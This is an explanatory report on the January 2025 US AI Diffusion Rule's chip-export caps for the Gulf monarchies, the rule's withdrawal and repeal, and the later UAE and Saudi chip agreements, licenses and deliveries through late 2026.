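# The Gulf states under the US AI Diffusion Rule and the chip agreements that followed

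## How the January 2025 rule limited chip exports to the Gulf

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US export regulation commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, capped how much advanced AI computing hardware most countries could import. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply. BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). The caps applied to all six Gulf monarchies: Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

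The Trump administration told officials in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. But exports of these chips to the Gulf states had already required US licenses for more than a year before the rule appeared, and withdrawing the rule did not end that requirement.

### The license requirement of October 2023

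An export license is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a particular export, often with conditions attached. In October 2022, BIS began requiring licenses to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. It argued then, and again a year later in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that AI models trained on such chips can help a military design weapons of mass destruction and other advanced weapons, and can power mass surveillance. In BIS's view, China wants the chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. The controls also cover chips made outside the United States if their makers rely on certain US technology or software.

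That 2023 rule brought in the Gulf. US export regulations sort countries into lists called Country Groups, and from 17 November 2023 BIS required licenses for advanced chips going to three of them: D:1 (countries of national-security concern), D:4 (missile-technology concern) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China). It spared countries that also appeared in A:5 or A:6, two lists of closer partners. None of the Gulf monarchies did. ArentFox Schiff's *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May*, a law firm's guide to the change, names all six among the countries that now needed a license. Another firm's note, Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, explains the additions by a heightened risk of diversion to China, and uses the UAE, then in D:4, as its example. (BIS has since changed the UAE's Country Group.)

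The new requirement in the 2023 rule was fairly lenient on paper. BIS adopted a "presumption of approval" for destinations other than Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, so an application would succeed unless officials found a reason to refuse it. The presumption did not apply to buyers that were headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or an embargoed country, so a Chinese cloud company could not get around the controls by opening a branch in Dubai. The rule gave Gulf buyers no figure for how many chips BIS would allow in total.

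### Three groups of countries

The January 2025 rule extended the license requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world and then relaxed it to different degrees.

Eighteen partners got the easiest terms: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and twelve European countries (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Spain, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland). Companies based there could generally import chips without a license after certifying how they would use them. BIS kept its presumption of denial for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. The caps applied to every other country, including the Gulf monarchies.

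Most writing on the subject calls this large remaining group "Tier 2", but the rule does not use that term. It defines the group only as destinations that are on neither of the other lists. The tiers come from analysts, such as the Washington think tank CSIS in *The AI Diffusion Framework* and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which put the vast majority of countries in a "second tier".

BIS gave several reasons for controlling exports to countries it did not regard as adversaries. One was diversion, and it cited public reporting that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. Fortune (2025) reported that Jake Sullivan, then the White House national security adviser, also cited remote access when he presented the rule, since a company that cannot import chips may still rent them over the internet.

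Another concern was the theft of model weights, the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training. Someone who steals an advanced model's weights can immediately copy them anywhere, and later enforcement cannot recover them. The rule therefore required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations and whose developers had not published the weights. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to license applications for recipients based outside the favored countries. The rule did not restrict ordinary use of these models through an app or API.

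The third reason shaped the caps most. Training a leading model takes a very large cluster of chips working together, so BIS concluded that it could influence where such training happened by controlling where large clusters went. It wanted them in places with a comparatively low risk of diversion or misuse. Without further commitments, Tier 2 countries could have only enough chips to build models "short of the frontier", in the rule's phrase.

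### How the rule counted chips

BIS set the caps in total processing performance, or TPP, because a count of chips would treat a fast chip and a slow one alike. The formula for a processor is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations (one multiplication and one addition) per second, in trillions. Manufacturers' data sheets usually count each of these as two operations, so the first two terms together are simply the advertised speed. If a chip has several processing units, their TPPs add up. If it runs at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Speeds that depend on skipping zeros in the data, which manufacturers like to advertise, do not count.

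A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more fell under the strictest category, 3A090.a. A chip reaches that threshold if it can perform 300 trillion 16-bit operations or 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Chips with a lower TPP could also fall into this category if they had enough performance per unit of area.

Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick when the rule came out, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,825. The country allocation, meaning the total that BIS would license to one Tier 2 country, was 790 million TPP, and

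790,000,000 ÷ 15,825 ≈ 49,900 chips.

This is the source of the familiar figure of 50,000 chips, which also appears in the White House fact sheet that accompanied the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). BIS very probably had the H100 in mind, because the quarterly limits it set for approved data center companies all divide by 15,825, roughly the H100's TPP, into round numbers of chips, from 40,000 to 320,000. A buyer of newer hardware would have reached the cap with fewer chips, since a chip with twice the H100's TPP counts twice as much toward it.

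The 50,000 limit was a single total for 2025 to 2027, though people often take it for a yearly quota. The regulation describes it as a "cumulative installed base" and specifies that the amount is not new capacity on top of the previous year's. A loosely worded sentence in BIS's preamble may have encouraged the mistake by referring to the total chips licensed "in a given calendar year", but the binding text required BIS to count cumulatively from 2025. Chips imported before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke or left the country were subtracted from the total.

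### Five ways to obtain chips

The country allocation got most of the attention, but a data center in the Gulf could also have received chips in other ways, some of which allowed far larger quantities.

| Route | Limit in TPP | Approximate H100s | Uses up the country allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception | 26,900,000 per buyer per calendar year | 1,700 | No |
| License within the country allocation | 790,000,000 per country, 2025–2027 | 50,000 | Yes |
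| Allocation doubled by government agreement | Up to 1,580,000,000 per country, 2025–2027 | 100,000 | Yes, but raises it |
| National validated end user | 633,000,000 in early 2025, rising to 5,064,000,000 in 2027, per company per country | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
| Universal validated end user | No fixed amount: at most 7% of the company's AI computing in any one Tier 2 country and 25% in all of them | Depends on the company | No |

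The low-volume exception was for universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses. Exporters did not need a license, but they had to get a certificate from the buyer and notify BIS. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, noted that these orders would not count against national caps. The chips had to come directly from the exporter, not through a distributor. The limit applied to the buyer's ultimate parent company across all its suppliers, so a conglomerate could not get more chips by ordering through subsidiaries.

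The rule's drafting left it unclear whether the exception covered chips going to the Gulf. The section that created the exception opened it to every destination except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. But a separate section, which restricts the use of all license exceptions, lists the ones that exporters may use for advanced chips going to D:1 and D:4 countries, and BIS left the new exception off that list. Read literally, that omission made the exception unavailable for Gulf buyers. This looks like an oversight, since BIS described the exception in its preamble as available outside Macau and the embargoed group, but a careful exporter would have asked BIS before relying on it to ship to Doha.

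Larger orders needed a license. BIS would presume to approve applications until the country had used up its allocation, after which its policy was to deny them. Applicants had to attach a purchase order for the actual quantity, and licenses would generally last one year instead of the usual four, which made it harder to reserve part of the allocation with speculative applications. BIS did not divide a country's allocation among buyers, so one customer's order for 50,000 H100s could in principle have used up Kuwait's allocation until the end of 2027, leaving nothing for ministries and hospitals that wanted more than the low-volume exception allowed.

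A government could get its country's chip allocation raised by up to 100% if it gave Washington assurances about protecting the chips. BIS would then add the country to a published list, which was empty when the rule came out. The White House described these agreements with governments more broadly, as aligning a country with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security.

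The main route for a Gulf company that wanted to build at scale was National validated end user (VEU) status. A VEU is a data center operator that BIS has approved in advance, so suppliers don't need a license for each shipment. BIS had opened this program to data centers in October 2024, and the January rule split it into two versions. Companies based in Tier 2 countries could apply for the National version, one country at a time. The Carnegie Endowment gave G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company, as an example of a firm that could gain much higher limits this way. A National VEU's chip limit rose each quarter, to the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. BIS said it had set these amounts about twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster it expected the most advanced models to need.

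To qualify, an operator had to meet the security baseline that the US government applies to its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, keep windows out of its server areas, and end any dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies. It could have no ties, including joint research, to military bodies that US export rules restrict. It had to give BIS a list of its customers and show that it could verify that the chips were still in the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers. It also needed help from its own government. One passage of the rule says Washington "may" seek government-to-government assurances, but the detailed guidelines require an arrangement between the two governments for eligibility and allow BIS to revoke the status if either side withdraws.

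Universal VEU status was open to companies based in the United States and the eighteen partner countries. A US cloud company that held it could build in the Gulf under a single worldwide authorization, giving BIS 180 days' notice before it shipped chips to a new data center. The company could place up to 7% of the AI computing that it and its affiliates owned in any one Tier 2 country, and up to 25% across all Tier 2 countries. A company with the equivalent of one million H100s, for example, could have put 70,000 in Saudi Arabia and another 70,000 in the UAE. US companies also had to keep at least half of their computing at home. Once a company reached the limit in a Gulf country, it could add chips there only if it also expanded elsewhere.

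If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed validated end user (VEU) status. This would have complicated a project where a Gulf investor bought the hardware and a US cloud company ran it.

A Gulf state could have used several of these routes at once. With a government agreement and one National VEU, it could have reached 420,000 H100 equivalents in 2027, not counting anything US cloud companies built there. BIS did not limit the number of National VEUs in a country. A country that had made no deal with Washington was capped at 50,000, again not counting US cloud companies' own data centers.

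Neither kind of VEU could train a controlled frontier model in a Tier 2 country without separate permission, but both could run finished models for customers there and adapt them within limits. A very large Gulf data center would have run AI models for the region, while the most advanced closed models would still have been trained in the favored countries.

### What was different for the Gulf

The rule introduced a new license requirement for most of the world. Poland and India, both in Tier 2, had been able to import H100s without a license, so for them the allocation was only a new limit.

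The Gulf monarchies had been applying for licenses since November 2023. They also still faced a license requirement, which Poland and India never had, for less powerful data center chips classified as 3A090.b, most of them with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800. The January rule kept this requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, so the older Country Group system continued to apply alongside the new caps. The requirement was a light burden in practice because BIS presumed approval for the Gulf, did not count these chips toward the allocation, and had an existing license exception that let exporters send many of them without an individual license.

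Under the 2023 rule, a Saudi buyer had a presumption of approval but could not know at what quantity it would stop holding. Under the January rule, BIS presumed approval up to 790 million TPP, promised to publish how much of that each country had used, and set out terms on which a company could get more. This helped a ministry that wanted a few thousand chips, because it could now see that there was room for them. But a state that planned to host several hundred thousand now faced a ceiling that had not existed before, and it could exceed that ceiling only by meeting security conditions set by Washington.

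## Gulf and industry reaction, and the withdrawal of the rule

G42, the UAE's leading AI company, had accepted security conditions of this kind before the rule existed. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the United States and China. Four months later, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement backed by security assurances to the US and UAE governments. Press accounts of the terms said G42 would remove Huawei equipment from its systems. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said one way to read the January rule was that it would "take the Microsoft-G42 deal and turn it into a general framework" (Pasquali, 2025, *Tighter US chip rules offer challenges and opportunities*).

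### Gulf pledges and private requests

In public, Gulf governments mostly talked about investment. MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment fund, joined the Stargate data center project in the United States as a founding investor in January 2025. In March, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the chairman of both G42 and MGX, met President Trump in Washington. The White House then announced that the UAE had committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in AI infrastructure, semiconductors, energy and manufacturing. The announcement contained no American promise on chips, but news reports citing people familiar with the talks said that Sheikh Tahnoon had come to press for easier access to them.

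Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, told Trump in a January phone call that the kingdom wanted to expand its investment and trade with the United States by $600 billion over four years. In February the kingdom committed $1.5 billion to Groq, a US chip designer, to expand a data center in Dammam. Qatar's best-known AI agreement in this period involved software more than hardware. It was a five-year deal with the US company Scale AI to use AI in public services.

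None of these pledges came with a public objection to the rule, so it is hard to tell how much the caps troubled each government, especially Qatar's. The UAE's wish for more chips is well documented, but mainly through reports of private talks and statements by Americans speaking for their own companies.

### The companies' objections

The US companies were blunter. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, called the rule a "200-plus-page regulatory morass" (Combs, *US chip export 'AI diffusion' rules are under the microscope*, The National). An unnamed Nvidia source told The National, an Emirati newspaper, that the rule would make it harder for allies such as the UAE to build capacity for non-frontier uses such as health care and research. BIS had, however, intended the low-volume exception for such buyers.

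Oracle published a series of posts criticizing the rule, which threatened its planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia. Barath Harithas of CSIS noted that the investment would probably have broken the rule's 7% limit. Other owners of data center projects in Malaysia, Brazil and India lobbied less visibly for repeal, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, a legal commentary from May 2025.

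Microsoft's objection matters more for the Gulf, because Microsoft was G42's partner and could have expected to do fairly well under the rule. Its president, Brad Smith, published the objection in late February. *Microsoft urges rule change on US exports of AI chips to Gulf* (Halligan, 2025) reports that Smith named the UAE and Saudi Arabia among the countries where the rule would hold back American data centers. He wrote that customers there now worried about getting enough American technology to support their growth. He predicted that they would look elsewhere, and that China would spread its AI technology as it had spread its 5G telecoms equipment a decade earlier.

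Harithas made a related argument at CSIS, but he did not expect Gulf states simply to switch to Huawei. He thought well-funded Tier 2 countries would comply in public while resenting a policy designed to keep them a generation behind, and would then gradually reduce their dependence. They might pool money for their own specialized chips, which would be good enough for most commercial work, and might also build on openly published models, whose most prolific developers were Chinese. He considered this a bigger risk to Washington than open defiance.

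### The case for the caps

Defenders of the rule pointed first to the Gulf's ties with China. In January 2024 the chairman of the US House committee on competition with China had asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42 over its links to Chinese companies, including Huawei. G42 denied wrongdoing. The Gulf also had cheap energy and state money, so it could host clusters large enough to matter if Chinese firms obtained the chips or rented time on them. According to Pasquali, the White House wanted to prevent any country in the middle group from becoming a back door for China, intentionally or not.

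Defenders also argued that the 50,000-chip figure was a misleading measure of what the Gulf could get. Even Harithas, who criticized the rule, listed the UAE among the countries that might gain. Its buyers already needed licenses, it had spent months negotiating over Microsoft and G42, and it was well placed to win National validated end user status, which had limits several times higher.

His own figures allow a rough check. G42 and Khazna, its data center company, had near-term plans for 406 megawatts of capacity across 13 campuses. An H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts once servers and cooling are included, so those sites could have held around 270,000 of them, within the 320,000 that one National validated end user could have reached in 2027. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so filling the sites with those might have exceeded the limit. G42 and Khazna also had a longer-term pipeline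 of 5 gigawatts across the Middle East, enough for more than three million H100s. The rule would therefore have allowed most of the UAE's near-term plans but very little of its longer-term ones.

Even an operator that qualified would have depended on continued US approval. Winter-Levy told Pasquali that the US government saw its conditions as responsible practice for anyone who wanted American AI, but could also use them as leverage "to extract geopolitical concessions". Gulf rulers may have objected more to that leverage than to the number of chips allowed.

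### Could China have supplied the Gulf?

Smith's prediction depended on a Chinese supplier having chips to spare. In 5G, Huawei could ship competitive equipment in quantity, and Gulf operators bought it. It was much weaker in AI chips in early 2025. CSIS put the speed of Huawei's Ascend 910B at 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, against 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best Blackwell chip. Of 263 AI models whose training hardware was known, only two had used Ascend chips. Even DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models had alarmed Washington that winter, had trained them on Nvidia hardware.

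At the speeds above, a Gulf state that had used up its allocation of 50,000 H100s and wanted the same computing power again from Huawei would have needed between 124,000 and 177,000 Ascend 910Bs, or very roughly half as many of the newer 910C, which joins two such processors. Estimates of the supply differ widely. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which CSIS cites, projected that China would make 1.8 million of the two chips by the end of 2025, and the order would have been a small part of that. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. On his figure, the order would have taken roughly a third to nearly nine-tenths of a year's production. Either way, Chinese companies were also short of chips and would have been supplied first.

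This makes immediate substitution implausible, as Harithas conceded. His argument and Smith's are stronger over a longer period, because a government choosing suppliers for a decade will care about secure access as well as which chip is faster today. But the allocation covered only 2025 to 2027, when China had little to offer, and BIS could have raised it afterwards. The caps never took effect, so nobody can observe what Gulf buyers would have done under them.

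### The announcement of May 2025

Few people expected the new administration to drop the rule. In February, Harithas thought Trump would more likely than not keep and expand it as a bargaining tool. Halligan cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials were considering strengthening the restrictions while simplifying them. On 7 May, a Commerce Department spokesperson told reporters that the department would replace the rule with a simpler one.

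The formal announcement came six days later. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit agency, describes two versions of the press release. The department wrote that it had "initiated" a rescission in a PDF dated 12 May, but used the word "announced" on the web page it published on 13 May. Trump landed in Riyadh on 13 May, beginning a tour that also took him to Qatar and the UAE, where he and his hosts announced large AI agreements. Exporters would have had to start complying with the rule on 15 May, the day he reached Abu Dhabi.

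The difference in wording mattered because the department had not repealed anything. A US agency normally repeals a regulation by issuing another one, and BIS had not begun to do so. Kessler had told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, and the department had promised a replacement. The department later confirmed to GAO that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until BIS finished that work.

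Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the department should have sent its announcement to Congress, which can vote down new rules. The department argued that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed in May 2026, noting that the non-enforcement policy applied to everyone the rule covered and that the department itself had said it would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace". GAO concluded that the policy was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. The planned repeal did not have to be submitted yet because it was not final. BIS did not start enforcing the caps in response to the decision.

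The announcement removed the prospect of caps for the Gulf states but left the 2023 license requirement in place. National Law Review remarked at the time how odd it was that Saudi Arabia and the UAE were reportedly agreeing to buy American chips while US regulations still restricted those purchases because of diversion risk. Gulf companies also lost the predictability that the published limits would have given them.

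The January rule added to the confusion because BIS had used it to move some of the older license requirements to a different part of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026). Exporters began asking whether those requirements had lapsed too for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS did not answer in formal guidance until 31 May 2026. Exporters still needed a license to supply such a company, wherever it received the chips, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

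### The guidance issued with it

BIS published three guidance documents alongside the announcement, all relevant to Gulf data centers. One concerned Huawei's Ascend chips. The Commerce Department said that using these chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The guidance was less sweeping. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) explains that BIS presumed the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D to be products of an export violation, because their makers had probably used American software or equipment without permission. General Prohibition 10 of the US export regulations forbids dealing in goods known to be involved in such a violation. A buyer could ask its supplier for proof of authorization, and BIS promised not to pursue anyone who obtained a chip only to test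 it. BIS issued an updated press release on 16 May.

The administration dropped the caps partly on the argument that they would drive customers to China. On the same day, it made using Chinese chips riskier, so a Gulf company that responded to American limits by ordering from Huawei could have faced US penalties.

In a second document, BIS addressed data centers that train AI models for Chinese customers. Suppliers might need a license if they knew the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS also warned that it could add foreign companies to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, for supporting such work even if they had broken no rule. In the third document, BIS listed warning signs of diversion and urged exporters to check new customers and cloud providers, especially those outside a group of countries called A:1, which included none of the Gulf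 monarchies.

These warnings did not ban renting computing power to Chinese firms. BIS had held since 2009 that remote access to a computer is not in itself an export, as the law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. According to National Law Review, repeal would leave cloud services for ordinary Chinese AI development largely unrestricted. BIS addressed that gap only in November 2026, with a new control on remote access.

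### From a promised replacement to repeal

BIS never issued a replacement for the rule. It stated in a 2025 regulatory agenda that it would rescind parts of the rule and issue "a more streamlined framework" for exporting AI technology. Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows federal rulemaking, recorded that a final rule under the same file number, retitled "AI Action Plan Implementation", reached the White House for review in February 2026. But on 14 July Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule and would concentrate on other rulemaking, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Four days earlier, BIS had put separate terms for the UAE into effect.

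The repeal took effect on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the announcement, as part of a regulation mostly about other things. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule's provisions and stated that the agency had never enforced them. Gayed's investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) lists the deletions, which include the worldwide license requirement, the country allocations, the exceptions for favored partners and for low-volume orders, the validated end user framework for data centers, and the controls on model weights.

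Two parts of the rule survived, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). One is License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which lets exporters send controlled items to certain companies abroad for chipmaking. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, under which the United States claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology. The second changed little for the Gulf, since BIS had already extended that authority in 2023 to chips bound for the region. The November regulation also restored the earlier license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which had first brought the Gulf under the controls.

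## The UAE and Saudi chip agreements, and the chips delivered

With the caps gone and the license requirement still in place, the Gulf's supply of chips depended on what Washington would license. The UAE and Saudi Arabia both signed AI agreements with the Trump administration, and their companies announced very large purchase plans, but neither the agreements nor the plans authorized any shipments. According to press reports, the UAE's draft agreement covered 500,000 chips a year. Six months later, the Commerce Department licensed G42 to buy 35,000.

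### The UAE framework and Stargate UAE

The two governments announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership on 15 May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. They also unveiled plans for a 10-square-mile, 5-gigawatt data center campus in the emirate, starting with 1 gigawatt. According to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and American companies would operate the data centers. The campus would supply computing power to US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. The UAE promised strict measures to prevent diversion of the chips, and both governments agreed to improve checks on who was using them.

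The Emirati version, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), is a few paragraphs long. It adds that a joint working group would start within 30 days to carry out the commitments and monitor progress. Neither text specifies how many chips are involved or mentions China, although Reuters later described the deal as the UAE agreeing to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology.

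The UAE also agreed to invest in, build or finance US data centers "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). If the UAE completes the whole campus, that means paying for another 5 gigawatts of data centers in the United States.

The figure of 500,000 chips a year comes from unnamed sources who described a draft. Freifeld wrote in the Reuters report *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* that the arrangement would run from 2025 until at least 2027 and possibly until 2030. G42 would get 20% of the chips, or 100,000 a year, and the rest would go to US companies such as Microsoft and Oracle that might build data centers in the UAE. Bloomberg reported, in a story Fortune ran as *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), that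 G42's share over the life of the deal would equal 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, and that the terms could still change.

These figures fit the size of the campus. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated in January 2026 that a gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips. By that estimate, imports through 2027 would have been enough for 3 gigawatts, and the full 5 gigawatts would have taken five years of imports.

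G42 is building the first gigawatt, a cluster called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank at a cost of about $30 billion. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, according to the May 2025 *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025).

Microsoft had its own licenses, separate from G42's, and got chips into the UAE earlier. Microsoft said in November 2025 that licenses from the Biden administration had let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there. In September 2025 the Commerce Department licensed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more, as GB300s, the most advanced model Nvidia was then selling. These counts are high because an A100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of only about 5,000. If Microsoft calculated equivalence by TPP, the measure used in the export rules,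 its licenses together covered about 410 million TPP, roughly half of what the January 2025 rule would have allowed for the whole country.

### Humain's purchases

Saudi Arabia began with company deals. The crown prince launched Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, on 12 May 2025, the day before Trump arrived in Riyadh. NVIDIA (2025) announced a partnership with Humain the next day. Humain would build data centers with up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years, using several hundred thousand Nvidia chips, starting with 18,000 GB300s. Humain also agreed to a $10 billion deal with AMD, Nvidia's main US rival, according to RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*. Humain and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, planned to invest more than $5 billion in infrastructure, services and training.

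The agreement between the two governments came six months later, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington. MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025) reports that the State Department listed the supply of advanced semiconductors among the subjects of this Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) refers to an AI memorandum of understanding and promises the kingdom access to leading American systems while "protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". It gives no quantities.

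Humain announced on 19 November that it would deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years (HUMAIN, 2025). The plan covered sites in both Saudi Arabia and the United States, and Humain did not say how it would divide the chips between them. Those it installs in the United States need no export license. Many later accounts nonetheless treat the 600,000 as a Saudi import figure.

The same announcement included two large projects inside the kingdom. Humain and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would build a group of data centers around a main site of more than 500 megawatts, where xAI would train and run its Grok models. AWS would install and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in an "AI Zone" in Riyadh. Adding up the figures from these announcements would count some chips twice. For example, xAI's first cluster was to use about 18,000 GB300s, which Humain described as the ones it had announced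 in May.

### The licenses of November 2025

A few hours after Humain's announcement, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. That was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year in G42's share of the draft deal, and under 6% of Humain's 600,000. xAI's first cluster would use more than half of what Humain was authorized to buy.

The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says the approvals were conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It says BIS was discussing these requirements with the companies and would monitor compliance, but the department did not publish them. Hawkins's *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* reports that people familiar with the approvals would not describe the security conditions either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether G42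 and Humain faced anything like the published conditions for validated end users under the January 2025 rule, such as customer lists and proof that the chips were still in the country.

Soliman called the 35,000 chips modest and thought the approval mattered mainly as a precedent for much larger approvals. He urged the department to publish the requirements so that other companies could plan around them. He also wanted a fixed period between approval and delivery, because a chip is most valuable only for the short time before the next generation appears.

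Why did it take six months to get from the May announcements to these licenses? Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis from July 2026, attributes the delay to disagreements within the US government. The Commerce Department reportedly held back approvals while it pressed the UAE to make good on its investment pledges. State Department officials hinted that they still had concerns about sending sensitive technology to the UAE, perhaps because of G42's reported ties to Huawei. Members of Congress repeated intelligence agencies' warnings about the country's wider relationship with China. (The same article raises an Emirati investment in a Trump family business, which has since become a political dispute of its own.)

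Most of this concerns the UAE and does not explain why Humain waited just as long. The department may have wanted to treat the two rivals alike, or to have something to announce during the crown prince's visit.

### How 35,000 GB300s compare with the old cap

The January 2025 rule would have limited each Gulf state to 790 million TPP in licensed chips through 2027, the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. Nvidia publishes the GB300's performance for a full rack containing 72 graphics processors, and the rack performs about 1,080,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second if speeds that depend on skipping zeros are left out. That is 15,000 trillion per processor. Multiplying by the bit length gives

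15,000 × 4 = 60,000 TPP.

At 8 or 16 bits the result is only 40,000, but the regulations count whichever is highest. For the whole authorization,

35,000 × 60,000 = 2,100,000,000 TPP,

or about 2.7 times the old country allocation, and the equivalent of roughly 133,000 H100s.

This assumes that one "GB300" means one graphics processor. Nvidia also uses the name for a unit that combines two graphics processors with a conventional processor, and the Commerce Department did not say which it meant.

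| How to count 35,000 GB300s | TPP per unit | Total TPP | Multiple of the old allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One processor each | 60,000 | 2.1 billion | 2.7 |
| One processor each, ignoring 4-bit speed | 40,000 | 1.4 billion | 1.8 |
| Two processors each | 120,000 | 4.2 billion | 5.3 |

Power consumption suggests that each chip is a single processor. Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center. Humain plans to use 14 megawatts for about 6,000 chips of the same generation, and at that rate 35,000 would need about 82 megawatts. Twice as many processors would need more than 160 megawatts.

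Either license would therefore have far exceeded the cap, even if Washington had doubled the country's allocation. But a validated end user could have exceeded the cap, reaching the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 and 270,000 a year later. If G42 had qualified, it would have had to wait a little for its 35,000 GB300s, but could have had about twice as many by the end of 2026. If the 500,000 chips a year in the draft UAE deal were GB300s, a single year's imports would have come to 30 billion TPP, or 38 times the country's three-year allocation.

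### What had arrived by late 2026

Just Security reports that only a "first batch" of chips had reached the UAE's G42 by July 2026, when BIS gave approved Emirati bodies access without a license, and that nobody had said how many chips that was. Satellite images show construction continuing at Stargate UAE, but in late October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts as expected to operate that year.

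At the rates above, it takes between 70,000 and 100,000 GB300s to use 200 megawatts. G42's November 2025 license would have covered at most half of those chips, so the rest had to come under its American partners' licenses, another license of its own or the new rules of July 2026.

Humain has shown more evidence of chips delivered and in use. It received at least some Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300, in December 2025. By September 2026 it was running a cloud service on B300s, which use the same graphics processor as the GB300 in a different server design. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce was an early customer and used the service for inspections and fraud detection. Humain reported that customers were already using more than 90% of the cluster, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud*. A small cluster is easier to fill, however, and Humain planned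 to reach only about 35 megawatts by mid-2027.

Chips from other American companies have also reached Saudi Arabia. AMD's MI355X processors were serving customers there by September 2026, and Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports plans for up to 250 megawatts more from 2027. Humain has installed 1,024 Qualcomm accelerators for running trained models, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN deploys 1,024 Qualcomm AI 100 accelerators*.

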